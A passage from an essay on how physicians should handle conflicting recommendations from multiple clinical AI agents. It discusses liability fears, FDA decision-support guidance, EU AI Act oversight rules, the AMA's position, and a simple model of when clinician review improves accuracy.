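Some clinicians already worry about such records. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds. Twenty-one (32%) felt legally vulnerable when they overrode it, and only two (3%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. One wrote, "It could potentially 'frame' me." Several complained that the AI's results sometimes arrived late, and some feared liability if a result appeared after they had signed their report. A conflict display would raise the same problem if an agent changed its recommendation after the physician had decided.

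For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians about a hypothetical system that recommended drug doses. One worried about having to explain in court why they had rejected its advice and which guidelines they had relied on. Most said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, partly because following it might expose them to liability. The mock-jury results suggest the opposite risk, that jurors may punish a physician for ignoring an AI that turns out to be right.

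These fears could affect care. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the patient's images, and in the experiment with sham chest X-ray results, radiologists agreed with wrong AI output more often when it stayed on file. With conflicting outputs on file, a physician might choose whichever recommendation is easier to defend, or order another test. A short note of her reasons or a second check of the AI results could help, though both take time. One of Mansi and Riedl's physicians felt much more comfortable prescribing a drug after documenting a specialist's view, and Bernstein's team found that double-checking AI results could reduce malpractice risk, according to Bettelheim.

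In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) propose that AI tools should give clinicians information but no recommendations until the law makes developers share liability. They ran simulated consultations in which British diabetes and obstetrics clinicians used different kinds of AI support. Most preferred relevant facts and risk figures without a recommended treatment. Lawton and colleagues argue that a clinician who rejects a recommendation will have to justify that decision in court if the patient comes to harm. They use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who takes the blame for other people's design decisions.

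Under this proposal, the physician would see the woman's risks of stroke and bleeding but not the recommendations "restart now" or "wait four weeks". The physician would have no recorded advice to contradict, though the agents could still disagree about the figures. The main objection is that information alone may not improve decisions enough. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches with 35 clinicians who treated simulated children with serious injuries. Compared with no AI, a summary with recommendations significantly improved their decisions, but a summary alone did not. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish which works better.

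Participants in Mastrianni and colleagues' study also feared legal consequences if they ignored a recommendation, and one surgical resident thought junior doctors would find it harder to ignore one. Disagreement between AI agents might make it easier, because a junior doctor who rejects one agent's advice can cite the other's.

### The American rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Under the law, software that meets all of four conditions is not a device. FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains these conditions, and the table applies them to a display for the woman's anticoagulant.

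| Condition | Would the conflict display meet it? |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces | Yes, if the agents read only written records; no, if one reads the endoscopy images |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as records and guidelines | Yes |
| It supports the clinician with recommendations but does not direct her judgement | Probably, if it shows both options; doubtful for one merged answer |
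| It lets the clinician review the basis of each recommendation independently | Only if it shows enough evidence and the decision is not urgent |

Under the condition on recommendations, the FDA accepts lists of options, including ranked ones, and gives a list of treatments for atrial fibrillation as an example. Software that produces a single specific recommendation normally fails this condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

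This exception is new. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the 2022 guidance plainly classed software that gave one answer instead of a list as a device, and the FDA has dropped that wording. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA does not say how developers should decide when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

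The exception for cases with only one appropriate option fits a merged answer poorly when the agents conflict because the evidence is thin or because they weigh risks differently, since more than one option is probably appropriate in those cases. If one agent has misread the record, there may be only one appropriate option, but the software would have to detect the mistake to recommend that option.

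The FDA recommends giving the reviewing clinician a plain-language account of how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. A display with only two buttons, marked "restart" and "wait", would not be enough. A full transcript of the agents' debate would give too much information, and the FDA also wants developers to avoid information overload. A display like MDTRoom, which links each conflict to the disputed evidence, comes closer to what the FDA recommends. Its developers would still need to describe clinical validation, which research prototypes largely lack.

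Software for urgent decisions fails this condition however good its display is, because the FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. The physician can probably take an hour over the anticoagulant, but a doctor treating sepsis may not have that long. Software that fails a condition is regulated as a device, not banned. Meeting all four conditions does not show that clinicians catch errors, since the conditions concern what the software is for and what it lets clinicians review.

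### The European rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, termed "automation bias" in the article. AI decision-support software generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment under EU law. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028.

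A side-by-side display would help a physician interpret the output and leave her free to reject both recommendations. She could also override a merged answer, but if it hid a serious conflict, she could hardly understand the system's limits in that case.

The requirement on automation bias is harder to judge. A conflict reminds the physician that an AI can be wrong, but visible agreement may make her less alert, as it made the used-car buyers. A developer could address this by showing how often the agents have been wrong when they agreed. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch, so a display could comply even if physicians using it caught few of them.

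### Who should have the final say

The American Medical Association, the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, wants physicians to keep final authority. In August 2026 it published a framework that lists clinical judgement and human connection among physicians' lasting responsibilities. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios, "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop" (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). This position is most convincing when AI recommendations conflict over values, which the physician can discuss with the patient.

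In November the AMA also called for laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. According to Bettelheim, the AMA argued that a physician may be unable to tell that an AI relied on incomplete test results or an outdated diagnosis. It is unclear how such laws would apply when AI recommendations conflict. If a system is intended to let the physician choose between recommendations, its developer could argue that the physician alone is responsible for a wrong choice.

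The strongest objection to the AMA's position is that a physician's final decision may be worse than the AI's. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made this case in *JAMA* in August 2026, relying partly on the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding people to a stronger AI lowered performance. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises another of their examples, in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians using it scored 76%. According to Medical Economics, they attribute such results to people's distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among experts, and to the loss of skill that may come with relying on AI. They expect AI to be ready to work alone on some medical tasks by 2030.

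Their argument, if applied to conflicts, would favour letting the system settle them. But their evidence concerns ordinary cases rather than conflicts, and almost all of it comes from written cases and simulations, where the AI receives the relevant facts. In a clinic, the agents may lack the second endoscopy report, and a physician who finds it can correct a mistake the agents cannot. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in AI care.

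The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. The same reasoning supports a performance-based rule, under which a hospital would assign each kind of decision according to how accurate the clinician and the AI are and whether they make different mistakes. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. The clinician corrects a share $c$ of its errors and replaces a share $f$ of its right answers with wrong ones. Her review improves accuracy when

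$$c\,e > f\,(1-e)$$

If the clinician makes the same mistakes as the AI, $c$ is low and her review adds little. The ear specialists corrected about 55% of their model's errors but gave wrong answers on about 8% of the images it had classified correctly. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, review at these rates would correct about three errors per 100 cases and introduce about eight. If the AI were wrong in 39% of cases, as the majority was in some of the two-to-one splits between agents, it would correct about 21 errors and introduce about five. Review by the same clinician could therefore increase errors in ordinary cases but reduce them when agents disagree.

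These rates may be different for conflicting recommendations, so a hospital would have to measure $c$, $f$ and $e$ on those cases, and again after each major software update. The main objection to a performance-based rule is that scoring requires a correct answer, and conflicts over values do not have one.

In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that an algorithm can improve on a physician's judgement only if it sometimes contradicts her, but physicians do not know how to use advice that conflicts with what they believe. They therefore argue that algorithms must be able to change physicians' minds when the physicians are wrong, as well as make accurate recommendations. They suggest structured procedures for working through a disagreement. When agents conflict, the physician might, under such a procedure, write down her own plan,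 open the evidence each agent cites, and say what finding would change her decision.

A more persuasive algorithm may also change physicians' minds when they are right, as citations for wrong AI answers sometimes did in the dermatology experiment. Two agents that argue well for opposite treatments could leave the physician with the same problem, unless the procedure directs her back to evidence she can check, such as the second endoscopy report.
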